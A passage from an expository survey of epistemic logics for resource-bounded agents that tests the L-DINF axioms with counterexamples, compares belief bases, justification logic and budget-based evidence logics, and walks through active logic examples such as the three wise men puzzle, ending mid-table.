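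The robot's background knowledge does not distinguish between these worlds. Its list of beliefs contains one set, {w1}, and its list of executable actions contains one inference, ↓(p,q). Both lists are the same in all three worlds, as C2 and D1 require.

The shutter is closed only in w1, so {w1} is the set for p and the robot explicitly believes that the shutter is closed. The set for q is {w1, w2}, which is not on the list, so the robot does not believe that the seedlings are in the dark. It has background knowledge that p implies q, because the seedlings are in the dark in every world where the shutter is closed. The inference ↓(p,q) would therefore succeed and add {w1, w2} to the list. Since the robot can execute this inference, ♦Bq is true.

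The same reasoning applies in w2 and w3, so ♦Bq is true in every world the robot considers possible. Therefore K♦Bq is true, which means the robot has background knowledge that it can infer q.

But the robot does not explicitly believe that it can infer q. The set for ♦Bq, {w1, w2, w3}, is not on the list, so B♦Bq is false. Costantini and Pitoni describe their agent as aware of the actions it can execute and of how many steps it needs to reach an objective. In this model, that awareness exists only in idealised long-term memory. The robot cannot use "I can infer that the seedlings are in the dark" as a premise, for example to decide that the inference is worth making.

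A statement is inferable if the agent can reach it from its beliefs, even when those beliefs are false. If the actual world is w3, perhaps because a neighbour has opened the shutter, the robot still believes that the shutter is closed, so it can still infer q whether or not the seedlings really are in the dark.

### Testing the published axioms

Costantini and Pitoni list 26 axioms and rules and state that they are sound, except for the last few, which concern ♦ᵏ. The three-world model shows that axiom 22, which is not among those exceptions, also fails:

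♦Bφ → B♦φ

When φ is q, the left side, ♦Bq, is true. The right side is B♦q, where ♦q means that q is true after some executable inference. Inferences do not change facts about the world, so ♦q is true in exactly the worlds where q is true, namely w1 and w2. The set {w1, w2} is not on the robot's list, so B♦q is false.

The failure is serious because, if the axiom held, an agent would already believe every plain fact it could infer. Whenever an agent can execute at least one action, ♦q and q are true in the same worlds, so B♦q is equivalent to Bq. For plain facts, axiom 22 therefore reduces to ♦Bq → Bq. This covers facts the agent could infer in one step, and repeating the argument covers any number of steps. Adding a second B, to get ♦Bφ → B♦Bφ, does not help, because B♦Bq is also false.

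A weaker principle does hold in all models:

♦Bφ → K♦Bφ

If an executable inference leads to a belief in φ, then in every world the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one, the agent can execute the same inference (by D1) with the same effect on its beliefs (by C2), but the semantics supports no self-knowledge beyond this.

The axioms for counting steps have a different problem. Axiom 11 correctly requires an action to be executable:

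exec(α) ∧ [α]φ → ♦φ

Axiom 24 omits this requirement:

[α]φ → ♦¹φ

Axioms 25 and 26 omit it for two and three steps. With the inference ↓(p, q ∨ ¬q), the robot would conclude from the closed shutter that the seedlings are either in the dark or not. The inference would succeed because the conclusion is a logical truth. But it is not on the robot's list, and the only inference on the list leads to a different belief. So the left side of axiom 24 is true and the right side is false.

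With axiom 24, executability would no longer matter. The robot could reach any consequence of p in one step, including the wilting of the seedlings, and L-DINF would lose its advantage over DLEK. The omission looks like a slip, because Costantini and Pitoni write that an agent can carry out such a sequence only if all its actions are executable in its present state. The corrected version for two steps is:

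exec(α₁) ∧ exec(α₂) ∧ [α₁][α₂]φ → ♦²φ

This follows from applying axiom 11 twice, since inferences don't change the list of executable actions. The same method works for any fixed number of steps, so the axioms can go beyond three.

Two other entries need small corrections. Axiom 19, p → ♦p, fails for an agent that cannot execute any actions. Axiom 17, which describes the effect of ⊢, has a B where the definition of the action requires a K. With the axiom as printed, Bob would infer that the person is resting and still not believe it, unless he also explicitly believed the trivial statement "she is resting if and only if she is resting".

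Inferences about the agent itself also need extra care. Balbiani and colleagues guaranteed the effects of DLEK's actions only for plain sentences. Costantini and Pitoni state the same guarantees without this restriction, but they fail for sentences like Moore's. If the robot infers from p that "the seedlings are in the dark, and I do not believe that they are", the inference makes the sentence false, and the robot does not end up believing it.

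Costantini and Pitoni call ♦ an experimental feature and say that its formalization is incomplete. Their completeness theorem, by which every consequence that holds in all models has a proof, covers L-DINF without ♦. They also describe the agent's introspective abilities as limited and present the logic as a first step towards self-aware agents. *A Trust Extension of L-DINF for Explainable Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Costantini and Pitoni, 2026) defines a language that includes exec but not ♦. It still requires the list of executable actions to be the same in all worlds that the agent cannot tell apart.

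### One belief about itself brings all the others

In the three-world model, putting the missing belief on the robot's list would turn all of the robot's background knowledge into explicit belief. For B♦Bq to be true, the list must contain the set {w1, w2, w3}. A DLEK agent acquires the same kind of set when it perceives a trivial truth, and all its background knowledge becomes explicit belief as a result.

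This follows from three of the published axioms:

- **Axiom 6:** Bφ ∧ K(φ ↔ ψ) → Bψ
- **Axiom 7:** Bφ → KBφ
- **Axiom 12:** exec(α) → K exec(α)

Suppose the robot explicitly believes some truth about its own beliefs or executable actions, such as "I believe that the shutter is closed". By axiom 7, this truth is also part of its background knowledge. By axiom 12, so is any other truth of this kind, such as "I can execute ↓(p,q)". Both sentences are then true in every world the robot considers possible, so it knows that they are equivalent. By axiom 6, it therefore explicitly believes the second sentence as well.

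The same argument applies to truths about what the robot does not believe or cannot execute, because the S5 axioms for K make these background knowledge too. It also applies to the rest of the robot's background knowledge, including tautologies and the rule that a closed shutter leaves the seedlings in the dark.

A robot with {w1} and {w1, w2, w3} on its list would thus believe that it can infer q, that it does not yet believe q, and that every theorem of the logic is true, however long its proof. It would also have a correct belief about each of the infinitely many inferences it cannot execute. But it would still not believe q, because it would not have combined its belief that the shutter is closed with its belief that a closed shutter leaves the seedlings in the dark.

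Getting there takes only one inference. Suppose that ↓(p, Bp) is executable, so that the robot can go from "the shutter is closed" to "I believe the shutter is closed". This is about the most modest introspection possible, but the new belief corresponds to {w1, w2, w3}, so the robot gains all the others too.

The robot's false beliefs about itself also cannot be distinguished from contradictions. If the robot does not believe q, then "I believe q" is false in every world it considers possible, so the set of those worlds where the sentence is true is empty. The empty set also represents every contradiction, so a robot that is wrong about one of its own beliefs believes that the shutter is both open and closed.

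The agent cannot have partial self-awareness. It cannot recognize that it can infer one thing while missing that it can infer another, or be right about most of its abilities and wrong about a few. Agents with limited resources ordinarily have such gaps and errors.

Costantini and Pitoni warn that their agents cannot distinguish between logically equivalent formulas. Axiom 6 goes further than this, because it treats any two sentences as the same if they are equivalent given what the agent knows, which also affects beliefs about the outside world. In the three-world model, "the shutter is closed" and "the shutter is closed and the seedlings are in the dark" are both true only in w1. The robot therefore believes the longer sentence before it makes any inference, and ↓(p,q) only lets it drop the first half.

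### Keeping beliefs about oneself apart

The most direct repair is to stop representing beliefs as sets of worlds. Lorini's belief bases represent explicit beliefs as sentences, and Axiom 6 does not hold for them. Lorini contrasts this with an earlier neighbourhood logic by Fagin and Halpern, in which explicit belief is closed under logical equivalence.

A belief base may also contain sentences about explicit beliefs, including the agent's own. The robot's base could consist of "the shutter is closed" and "I believe that the shutter is closed", which would give it only one explicit belief about itself. The rule that a closed shutter leaves the seedlings in the dark can go into what Lorini calls the common ground, the information that all agents take for granted. The robot then implicitly believes that the seedlings are in the dark, but it doesn't explicitly believe that or the longer sentence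 about the shutter and the seedlings.

The robot can also be wrong about itself in a limited way. For example, its base might contain "I believe that the window is open" but not "the window is open". A designer can exclude such errors by adding the condition Lorini and Romero call belief correctness, which requires every explicit belief to be true.

Without further conditions, belief bases give an agent very little self-knowledge. If the robot's base contains only "the shutter is closed", the robot does not even implicitly believe that it believes this, because its base is different in some of the worlds it considers possible. In a later version of the logic, Lorini offers variants with different forms of introspection, and also adds actions for expanding a belief base or forgetting part of it. Belief bases are also practical to compute with. *SAT for Epistemic Logic Using Belief Bases* presents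 software for reasoning with them that runs on common operating systems and robot hardware.

Belief bases would still need sentences with exec and ♦ to represent an agent that believes it can infer q. A base could then contain ♦Bq without containing every other truth about what the agent can do. The designer would also have to specify how such a sentence gets into the base, for example through a procedure that tries the agent's inferences. The agent's self-knowledge would then come from a computation that takes resources and could produce errors.

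Justification logic instead attaches a reason to each belief. In *The logic of justification*, Artemov uses the formula t:F for "t is a justification for F". An agent knows a sentence, on this approach, if there is a justification for it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic*.

Justifications combine like steps in a proof. If s justifies "if the shutter is closed, the seedlings are in the dark" and t justifies "the shutter is closed", then s·t justifies "the seedlings are in the dark". The term s·t shows which reasons the conclusion depends on and how they are combined. Many versions also have an operation that turns a justification t for F into a justification for the statement that t justifies F, so introspective claims have explicit justifications too.

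Costantini and Pitoni mention justification logic as an approach that avoids merging equivalent formulas. It would suit their interest in explanations, because each formula includes the reason for the belief. But the usual rules guarantee that the combined justification s·t exists whenever s and t do, even if the agent hasn't combined them. A logic of what an agent has worked out so far would need an extra way to mark which justifications the agent has constructed.

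Neither approach accounts for the cognitive capacity that introspection uses. Solaki's *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents* does, by treating introspection as a kind of inference. Each application of a rule uses up some of the agent's capacity, which may have several components, such as time, memory and attention. Some rules use more than others. Psychological experiments suggest that people find it harder to infer "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B" than to infer "B" from "if A then B" and "A", so the first rule uses more capacity.

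An introspective step adds one more "I know that" to something the agent knows. The agent can take this step only if it has the rule available and enough capacity left. Suppose the robot has five units of capacity, each introspective step uses two, and the robot knows the shutter is closed. After one step, it knows that it knows this. A second step adds another level and leaves one unit, which is too little for a third. Solaki calls this moderate introspection, in contrast to the standard logic, where the levels go on forever without using any capacity.

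Solaki's logic avoids the collapse because its models include impossible worlds. These worlds can also misrepresent the agent's remaining capacity, so the agent may not know whether it has enough left for its next step. D1 does not allow for this. *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners* (Solaki 2021) extends the approach to several agents and treats inference, introspection and reasoning about others as steps that each use resources.

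Solaki's 2019 language can express that the agent has the resources to apply a particular rule and what it would know after applying it, but it has no operator for saying that some rule within the agent's resources leads to a given conclusion. L-DINF has that operator but lacks the workable explicit introspection that Solaki's system provides. For an agent that has to answer questions about its own abilities, belief bases look like the easiest place to combine the operator with introspection, since they need only a larger set of permitted sentences and a procedure for adding them.

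### The proof as the explanation

Costantini and Pitoni argue that proofs can make an agent transparent to its users. If a user asks why the agent performed an action, the agent can present the sequence of inferences that led to it. Each entry contains an inference and a statement that it was executable. The conclusion of the last inference is do(a), where a is the action. The agent could then translate the proof into natural language.

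On the hot afternoon, the robot believes that the sun is shining (s) and that the shutter is open (o). It also has in working memory the rule that it closes the shutter when the room is heating up (h). Its proof has three steps, all of them executable:

| Inference | In plain English |
|---|---|
| ∩(s, o) | The sun is shining and the shutter is open. |
| ↓(s ∧ o, h) | Sun through an open shutter heats the room, so the room is heating up. |
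| ⊢(h, do(close)) | I close the shutter when the room is heating up, so I am closing it now. |

The robot could tell its owner, "I closed the shutter because the room was heating up. I concluded this because the sun was shining and the shutter was open." If these inferences started the motor, the explanation is faithful, and the owner can see which belief or rule to correct if she disagrees.

The rule in the last step is in working memory because background knowledge has to be true. If do(close) means that the robot actually closes the shutter, then "if the room is heating up, I close the shutter" is false whenever the room is heating up and the robot has not acted. That is when the robot needs the rule, so the rule could not be background knowledge then. Explicit beliefs may be false, so ⊢ avoids this conflict. Costantini and Pitoni also allow ↓ to end in a physical action, but the 2020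 logic has no truth condition for do, so the conflict does not become apparent.

The method works only for agents whose physical actions all come from inferences. Costantini et al. state this as a principle of L-DINF, writing that a sequence of mental inferences always triggers the execution of a physical action. If the robot also had a thermostat wired directly to the shutter motor, some of its actions would have no proof behind them. The robot might still construct a proof afterwards from its beliefs, and the result would look exactly like a real explanation without being faithful.

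The robot also has to record its inferences as it makes them, because an L-DINF model, like a DLEK model, contains only the resulting beliefs. The record doesn't cover the procedure that carries out do(close). If a wiring fault makes that procedure run the ceiling fan, the proof will still end with closing the shutter.

Even a faithful proof may leave out what the owner wants to know. Background knowledge is closed under consequence, so a designer could replace the first two steps with ↓(s, h) if the robot also knew that the shutter was open. The explanation would then mention the sun but not the shutter. Costantini, Formisano and Pitoni (2022) designed the syntax of a later version with human-level explanations in mind, but syntax alone does not determine how much reasoning goes into a single step.

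A proof also covers only the inferences that the robot made. The proof about the shutter doesn't mention the seedlings, so it doesn't show whether the robot could have foreseen the harm, which was the owner's other question. If r is "the seedlings will wilt", the answer is that ♦²Br was true just after the shutter closed, but Br was not. A designer can see this from the model. To give the answer itself, the robot would need ♦²Br as an explicit belief, and in L-DINF it cannot have that belief without acquiring all the others about itself.

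## Inference with budgets, groups and trust: later versions of L-DINF

In the 2020 version of L-DINF, an agent could repeat any inference on its list without limit. Costantini, Formisano and Pitoni (2021), in *A Logic of Inferable in Multi-Agent Systems with Budget and Costs*, gave every mental action a cost and every agent a budget. They also grouped agents, so that an agent whose budget is too small for an inference can ask the others in its group to contribute.

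### Paying for an inference

The models of the 2021 logic contain two new functions. B(i,w) is the budget of agent i in world w, and C(i,α,w) is what agent i would pay for the mental action α there. A group G can perform α if at least one member has α on its list of executable actions and every member can pay an equal share of the cost:

C(j,α,w) / |G| ≤ the smallest budget in G

Here |G| is the number of members, and j is the member for whom α costs least. A single agent counts as a group of one.

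The formula [G:α]φ means that φ holds after a member of G has performed α and the whole group has common knowledge of this. The members cooperate, so the logic treats the inference as if each of them had made it. Agents outside the group keep their old beliefs.

Costantini and colleagues illustrate this with four agents, each running a house with solar panels. An agent's budget is the energy left over from the day. Agent 1 believes that its house is hot, agent 2 that there are dirty clothes in the washing machine, and agent 3 that it is night and that someone is afraid of thieves. All four have the same background rules linking such beliefs to actions and can execute the same inferences.

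| Attempted inference | Who pays | Cost | Share | Budgets of agents 1 to 4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | | 10, 7, 8, 20 |
| Agent 1: the house is hot, so switch on the air conditioner | all four | 20 | 5 | 5, 2, 3, 15 |
| Agent 2: the clothes are dirty, so switch on the washing machine | all four | 12 | 3 | no change, because agent 2 has only 2 |
| Agent 3: join "it is night" and "someone fears thieves" | agent 3 | 1 | 1 | 5, 2, 2, 15 |
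| Agent 3: it is night and someone fears thieves, so close the shutter | all four | 8 | 2 | 3, 0, 0, 13 |

The washing machine stays off even though the group still has 25 units. With equal shares, the group can spend at most 8 units at that point, which is its smallest individual budget multiplied by the number of members. Agent 4 has 15 units, enough to make the inference by itself, but it does not believe that there are dirty clothes, and the 2021 language has no action that would let agent 2 tell it.

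Equal shares are only one possible policy. If the agents contributed in proportion to their budgets, the air conditioner would use about 4, 3, 4 and 9 units and leave them with 6, 4, 4 and 11. They would then have enough for the washing machine and the shutter as well, since the four inferences require 41 units in total and the group starts with 45.

The costs in this example poorly measure how much reasoning the agents do. Switching on the air conditioner takes one inference but costs twenty times as much as joining two beliefs, because the cost includes the electricity. In this version, physical actions always follow from mental ones, and the whole cost is assigned to the mental action. The 2026 version keeps separate budgets for mental and physical actions, which is a clear improvement.

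### Budgets that no formula mentions

The 2021 models require an agent's budget and costs to be the same in all worlds it cannot tell apart, as the 2020 models did for executable actions. This is meant to capture that an agent always knows what it has and what an inference would cost. But L-DINF's language omits costs and budgets to keep the complexity of the logic down, so Agent 2's background knowledge cannot include a sentence that means "I have two units left". Nor does exec help, because it only checks whether an inference is on some member's list, and for the washing machine it is true throughout.

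The omission also breaks the axioms. The 2021 axiom for inferences from background knowledge is:

[G:↓(φ,ψ)]Bᵢχ ↔ Bᵢ[G:↓(φ,ψ)]χ ∨ (Bᵢφ ∧ Kᵢ(φ → ψ) ∧ Kᵢ([G:↓(φ,ψ)]χ ↔ ψ))

The smart-home example is a counterexample to the logic's axiom. Let φ be "the clothes are dirty", and let ψ and χ both be "switch on the washing machine". Agent 2 believes φ and has the rule in its background knowledge, so the axiom's right side is true. The left side is false because the group lacked the budget for the inference, so agent 2 gained no belief.

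Adding a condition to the axiom would not be enough, because the language has no formula for the condition. Two models can differ only in whether agent 2 has 2 units or 3. They agree on every formula without mental actions, yet the washing-machine inference fails in one and succeeds in the other. So [G:α]Bᵢψ sometimes has no equivalent without the action, and the 2021 completeness proof fails because it relies on translating all actions away, as DLEK does. A repair would need a formula for "G's budget covers α" and further axioms for how spending on one action changes which actions the budget can cover next.

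Under another 2021 axiom, exec_G(α) → Kᵢ exec_G(α), agent i knows whatever its group can execute, but the models guarantee this only for actions on the agent's own list. If agent 4 is the only member able to make some inference, agent 1 may be unable to rule out a world in which agent 4 cannot make it either. Similarly, agent 1 knows its own budget but need not know whether agent 2 can pay its share, so it may not know whether asking for help will work.

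Shared inferences also make explanations harder. According to Costantini and colleagues, all four agents believe in the air-conditioning action after the first inference, though only agent 1 believed that its house was hot. By the axiom above, the other three should not have gained the belief, since they lack the premise. If a user asks agent 3 why the air conditioner is on, it can give the conclusion and the rule but not the premise. A faithful explanation has to include agent 1's belief, so the group would need a log of whose belief each step used.

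### Roles, preferences and loans

Over the next two years, L-DINF gained several features for determining which agent should act. In *Modelling Agents Roles in the Epistemic Logic L-DINF*, by Costantini, Formisano and Pitoni, an agent acts with its group's approval or on the group's behalf, and its role determines which actions the group allows. For instance, one of the four houses might be able to reset the street's fuse box when only another house has permission to do it.

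Each agent has a preference, a number for how willing it is to perform an action, and the group chooses the most willing of the agents who remain. According to Costantini et al., the group considers these preferences both when it makes plans and when it carries them out. A group without anyone in the right role can borrow an agent from another group.

These features make L-DINF more useful for designing teams, but they add nothing to an agent's account of its own reasoning. The grammars in the 2021 and 2026 papers both omit ♦, the operator for "some executable inference makes this true".

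A designer can partly rebuild it. If the only inferences are α₁ to α₄, then "the group can bring agent i to believe q in one step" becomes a list of four alternatives:

(exec_G(α₁) ∧ [G:α₁]Bᵢq) ∨ … ∨ (exec_G(α₄) ∧ [G:α₄]Bᵢq)

Two steps need 16 alternatives and three need 64. Unlike the 2020 version of ♦, this formula takes budgets into account, because an inference that exceeds the group's budget leaves agent i without the new belief. But whoever writes out the alternatives must already know every inference on the list.

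The formula can_do has changed as well. In the original logic of Costantini and Pitoni, an agent reached can_do(close) by a chain of inferences that also served as its plan for closing the shutter. In the 2026 version, can_do is true if the action is on the agent's list of physical actions, the agent's role allows it, and other agents trust the agent enough. The model determines whether these conditions hold, without any inference by the agent. The 2026 version keeps only two parts of the original notion, a way to test a particular inference and the assumption that agents know their own lists.

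### Allow, delegate or block

Trust entered L-DINF in August 2026. In the extension by Costantini and Pitoni, an evaluator K, which is a group of agents, assigns every agent one of five trust levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. A policy authority Π, which may be a different group, sets five thresholds for each physical action:

- **Intention:** the trust an agent needs to intend the action.
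- **Feasibility:** the trust it needs for can_do to be true.
- **Lending:** the trust a borrowing group must have in an agent from outside.
- **Blocking:** the level at or below which the agent may not act at all.
- **Autonomy:** the level from which it may act alone.

The blocking threshold must be lower than the autonomy threshold. The policy allows an action if the agent's trust level reaches the autonomy threshold, blocks it if trust is at or below the blocking threshold, and requires delegation if trust is between the two. Keeping K and Π separate lets a user who disagrees with an outcome ask whether the agent's rating was wrong or the policy was too strict.

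Costantini and Pitoni work through a cybersecurity incident. A sensor raises an alert and infers that an attacker has compromised a computer. The obvious response is to cut that computer off from the network. A junior analyst with medium trust can do this, and a senior responder in another group has very high trust. The thresholds for isolating the computer are:

| Threshold | Level | Junior analyst (medium) |
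|---|---|---|
| Intention | medium | reaches it |
| Feasibility | medium | reaches it, so can_do is true |
| Lending | high | does not apply, since the analyst's group is the borrower |
| Blocking | low | is above it |
| Autonomy | very high | falls short |

The outcome for the analyst is "delegate". The analyst's group borrows the senior responder, who prefers to restrict the computer's network access, a less disruptive action that serves the same purpose. The responder's trust level reaches the autonomy threshold for that action, so the policy allows it. If the authority raised the blocking threshold from low to medium, the policy would block the analyst outright, although can_do would still be true.

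A system with only "allow" and "block" would have to either stop a capable analyst or let a half-trusted one take a drastic step. Delegation avoids that choice. But the outcome depends only on the analyst's trust level and the two thresholds, so it can be "delegate" even when no senior responder is on duty. A separate condition covers whether one is available.

The link between beliefs and decisions is weaker than the scenario suggests. Under Costantini and Pitoni's definitions, an agent intends any action that it can perform and has enough trust for, although they present the response as the result of explicit cognitive steps, from alert to conclusion to action. With the same ratings and thresholds, the junior analyst would intend to isolate the computer even without an alert. The analyst may not believe that there is an attack, since the sensor perceives and infers as a group of one, and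 other agents do not share its beliefs. The trust rules can explain why the analyst had to delegate, but not why anyone wanted to isolate the computer.

The analyst also cannot fully represent the explanation. The language has a formula for trust levels, and the analyst automatically has its own background knowledge. But "allow", "delegate" and "block" are values of a function outside the language, so no agent can believe that the policy requires it to delegate. A designer can show the rule to a user, which makes the decision transparent to people but not to the agent.

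One of the new axioms, which states that can_do is true of an agent if one group can lend that agent for an action, needs correcting. Lending depends on how much the borrowing group trusts the agent, whereas can_do depends on the evaluator's rating. If the borrowing group highly trusts an agent whom the evaluator rates very low, lending is possible but can_do may be false.

Costantini and Pitoni acknowledge several limitations. Trust values come from outside the logic, which does not specify how K should arrive at them or revise them after a mistake. Trust does not regulate mental actions, so an agent cannot, for example, ignore a report because it distrusts the source. The paper also does not prove completeness for the language with trust. It proves only that formulas unaffected by trust behave as they did before, and relies on earlier versions of L-DINF for their completeness. If those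 versions kept the 2021 axioms for inference, the problem with budgets applies here too.

The evidence that the extension works is one scenario calculated by hand. Costantini, De Lauretis and Pitoni presented an executable simulator for L-DINF at a workshop in Salerno in June 2026. The trust paper cites the simulator as a prototype of the logic but does not report running the scenario on it.

### Guessing what another agent has inferred

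Every inference in an L-DINF group is common knowledge among its members, so they never have to guess what the others have just inferred. If agents cannot observe each other's thinking and have limited memory and computing power, nothing guarantees that they will ascribe the right beliefs to each other, however long they reason.

Suppose that Bob, the care robot, has room for two beliefs. He believes that the lamp is green, and from this he could infer either that the person is resting or that she needs no help. The first conclusion he draws fills his memory. Anne knows Bob's initial belief, his rules and the size of his memory, but not which inference he tries first. If she guesses wrong, she ascribes to him a belief that he will never have. With unlimited memory, Bob would eventually draw both conclusions, so either guess would become correct.

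Anne can fix this by ascribing a reasoning strategy to Bob as well, meaning an order of preference among formulas. If she knows his actual strategy, her beliefs about his beliefs become correct in the limit.

A 2022 version of L-DINF added an operator for reasoning about other agents' beliefs. L-DINF's models list the inferences an agent can make and their costs, but not which one it will make next. Common knowledge within the group supplies this missing information, but that is a strong assumption for robots that do much of their reasoning out of each other's sight. The same information is missing when an agent predicts its own conclusions. A robot that knows its budget covers either of two inferences, but not both, cannot work out from its list and budget which conclusion it will reach.

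### Evidence with a price

A logic can also include resources in its formulas. In *Knowledge on a Budget*, Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026) write F_aφ for "the resource a is enough to obtain evidence for φ". The resource may be time, energy, money or a security clearance, as long as there are suitable operations for choosing between two resources and for combining them. How resources combine depends on the case. A robot that walks two routes to inspect a building has to cover both distances, but if one piece of evidence takes three minutes of watching a data stream and another takes five minutes of watching the same stream, five minutes is enough for both.

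One principle of the logic is:

F_aφ ∧ F_bψ → F_ab(φ ∧ ψ)

If a is enough to obtain evidence for φ and b is enough to obtain evidence for ψ, then a and b together are enough to obtain evidence for both. An L-DINF agent cannot express anything like this about its budget.

Evidence may be misleading, so Majer and colleagues define justified belief with two budgets, one for obtaining supporting evidence and one for finding objections to it. An agent justifiably believes φ on budgets a and b if it can use a to obtain evidence for φ that is consistent with every piece of consistent evidence obtainable with b.

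One of their examples is a device that outputs a string of zeros and ones, where an observation takes as much time as the string is long. Suppose a light sensor reports once a minute, with 0 for dim and 1 for bright, and the true readings begin 0, 0, 1. A robot needs at least three minutes to establish that the third minute was bright. It can then observe 001, which no correct reading will contradict. But suppose there is also a faulty observation, 0000, which takes four minutes to obtain. The robot's belief is justified if the budget for objections is three minutes, but not if it is four, because the faulty reading can then be obtained and contradicts all the evidence for a bright third minute.

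Small budgets on both sides give what Majer and colleagues call superficial justification, as when someone in a hurry accepts a claim on social media after a quick look finds nothing against it. With a large budget for objections, a belief must withstand a thorough search for reasons against it. L-DINF has nothing comparable because its agents use their budgets only to reach conclusions, not to check them.

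However, the two logics assign costs to different things. In *Knowledge on a Budget*, observation has a cost and deduction is free. Evidence for φ is a set of situations in which φ is true, so it is also evidence for anything that holds in all those situations. If the seedlings are always wilted when the shutter is closed, a robot that obtains evidence that the shutter is closed also gets evidence that the seedlings are wilted at no extra cost, however long the argument connecting them. Majer and colleagues allow logical truths to have a cost, with hard mathematical proofs in mind, but their logic, like DLEK, cannot distinguish one logical truth from another, so a deep theorem has the same cost as "it is raining or it is not". L-DINF can assign a separate cost to each inference the designer lists, so it remains the better tool for measuring how much work a conclusion takes.

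*Knowledge on a Budget* has an advantage when agents are unsure of their costs. Its formulas can be nested, so F_aF_bφ means that a budget of a is enough to obtain evidence that a budget of b would be enough to obtain evidence for φ. Nesting adds little if costs are the same in every situation, because a true statement about costs is then true everywhere and takes no more of the budget to establish than a logical truth. But costs can also vary between situations. Checking the sky might cost the robot one unit if the curtain is open and five if it has to open the curtain first, and the robot may have to spend something to find out which. L-DINF excludes such cases by requiring an agent's costs to be the same in every world it considers possible.

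## Reasoning that keeps track of time: active logic

An L-DINF model contains an agent's beliefs but no record of when or how the agent reached them. Active logic makes that record part of the reasoning. Time passes in numbered steps, each inference takes one step, and the agent always has a belief about which step is current. The agent can therefore believe "at step 2 I did not know that the seedlings would wilt" and use that belief as a premise.

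Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990) set out the approach, originally called step logic, in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*. Most logicians studied the set of everything an agent could ever deduce, which Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call the "final tray". They wanted to study conclusions that come and go while the agent is still thinking. The name changed to active logic when researchers added features such as limited memory and the ability to learn new words.

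### What happens in one step

Active logic is a family of systems with different rules. The table gives the main rules of SL7, the most developed system in the 1990 paper. B(i, α) means that the agent explicitly believed α at step i. The original papers use the notation K(i, α) for this, but the K is unrelated to background knowledge.

| Rule | At step i | At step i+1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Now(i) | Now(i+1) |
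| Observation | | α, if the agent observes α at step i+1 |
| Inference | α and α → β | β |
| Noticing ignorance | α occurs inside a belief, but the agent does not believe α | ¬B(i, α) |
| Noticing a contradiction | α and ¬α | Contra(α, ¬α, i) |
| Inheritance | α | α, with two exceptions |

The agent inherits all its beliefs except those about the current time, which go out of date, and pairs of beliefs it has just recorded as contradictory. Another rule applies general statements to particular cases.

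Suppose that the household robot believes at step 1 that the shutter is closed (p), that a closed shutter leaves the seedlings in the dark (p → q), and that seedlings in the dark will wilt (q → r). Its main new beliefs are:

| Step | New beliefs |
|---|---|
| 2 | q, ¬B(1, q), ¬B(1, r) |
| 3 | r, ¬B(2, r) |

At step 3 the robot believes that the seedlings will wilt and also that it did not believe this one step earlier.

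The agent's knowledge of its own ignorance always lags by one step because, as Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis explain, adding "I do not believe α now" to its present beliefs would change the set of beliefs it had just inspected. The agent would also have infinitely many such sentences to add, since there are infinitely many things it does not believe. The rule avoids the first problem by looking back one step, and the second by covering only sentences that occur inside the agent's current beliefs.

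The clock lets an agent work to a deadline. In an example from *An Approach to Human-level Commonsense Reasoning*, someone with a noon lunch appointment works out at 11:30 that she should leave at 11:45. At 11:44, she works out that it is time to put on her coat. *Stop the World! I Want to Think!* argues that planning is itself an action, so an agent should count the time planning takes.

*Active Logics*, a 1999 technical report by Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues, applies active logic to the case of Dudley, who is 30 paces from a railway track and has until step 50 to free Nell from it. At each step he adds the current time to his estimate of the time he still needs for planning and acting, and he continues with the plan only if the total is at most 50. At step 4 his estimate is 9, so the total is 13. That estimate includes three steps for planning the run to the track but none for running.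 If each pace takes one step, the total should be 43, which still leaves him enough time.

### Do I have a brother?

Most people without a brother can say so at once, even if nobody has told them, because they reason that they would know if they had one. Robert Moore, who gave this example, developed autoepistemic logic to formalize such reasoning. In active logic, the agent searches its finite list of beliefs and draws a conclusion from what is missing.

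Let h stand for "I have a brother" and t for "my parents have two sons". The agent believes t → h and the following rule:

For every step x, if Now(x) and ¬B(x−1, h), then ¬h

In other words, if the agent did not believe a moment ago that it had a brother, it has none. The table compares an agent that has no evidence with one that starts out believing t:

| Step | No evidence | Starts with t |
|---|---|---|
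| 1 | t → h and the rule | t → h, the rule and t |
| 2 | notes ¬B(1, h) | infers h, notes ¬B(1, h) |
| 3 | infers ¬h | still believes h, infers ¬h |
| 4 | keeps ¬h | notes the contradiction at step 3 |
| 5 | keeps ¬h | drops both, infers h again |

The agent without evidence applies the rule correctly. At step 2 it believes both Now(2) and ¬B(1, h), so at step 3 it believes that it has no brother. An agent that already believes h at step 1 never concludes that it doesn't believe h, so the rule has no effect.

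The agent that starts with t infers h just as it notices that it did not believe h before and infers ¬h from that. It therefore holds a contradiction at step 3, and it drops both h and ¬h at step 5. It can immediately infer h again from t and t → h, but it cannot infer ¬h again, because it believed h at step 3.

Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues admit that this case works out "somewhat fortuitously". It would go wrong if the evidence arrived later and in a different form. Suppose the agent with no evidence hears from its mother at step 10 that it has a brother. It now believes both h and ¬h. It notes the contradiction at step 11 and drops both beliefs at step 12. Since h came from an observation, the agent has no premises from which to infer it again. At step 13 it notes that it did not believe h at step 12, and at step 14 it again concludes by default that it has no brother, despite what its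 mother said.

The wording of the rule matters too. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis consider the version "if it is now step x, then if I did not believe h at step x−1, I have no brother". The two versions are equivalent in classical logic, but from this one the agent that starts with t infers "if I did not believe h at step 1, I have no brother", and it keeps this sentence after step 1 is no longer recent. It then repeatedly infers ¬h from not having believed h at step 1, however often it notices the contradiction.

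### What silence tells the three wise men

An agent can also reason about how long other agents need to think. In Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues' version of the three wise men puzzle, the men sit in a column, all facing forwards. A king places a card behind each of them and tells them that every card is black or white and at least one is white. The man at the back sees the other two cards, the man in the middle sees only the front man's card, and the front man sees none. Each must announce the colour of his card as soon as he knows it. After several minutes of silence, the front man says that his card is white.

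If the front and middle cards were both black, the back man would know at once that his was white. The others can infer from his silence that at least one of those two cards is white. If the front card were black, the middle man could then conclude that his own was white. He is silent as well, so the front card must be white.

This argument works only if the others have had enough time to think. Elgot-Drapkin (1991), in *Step-Logic and the Three-Wise-Men Problem*, objects that earlier formalizations ignored this. Her solution follows the front man's reasoning, which takes 17 steps:

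| Step | What the front man concludes |
|---|---|
| 6 | The back man did not speak at step 3. |
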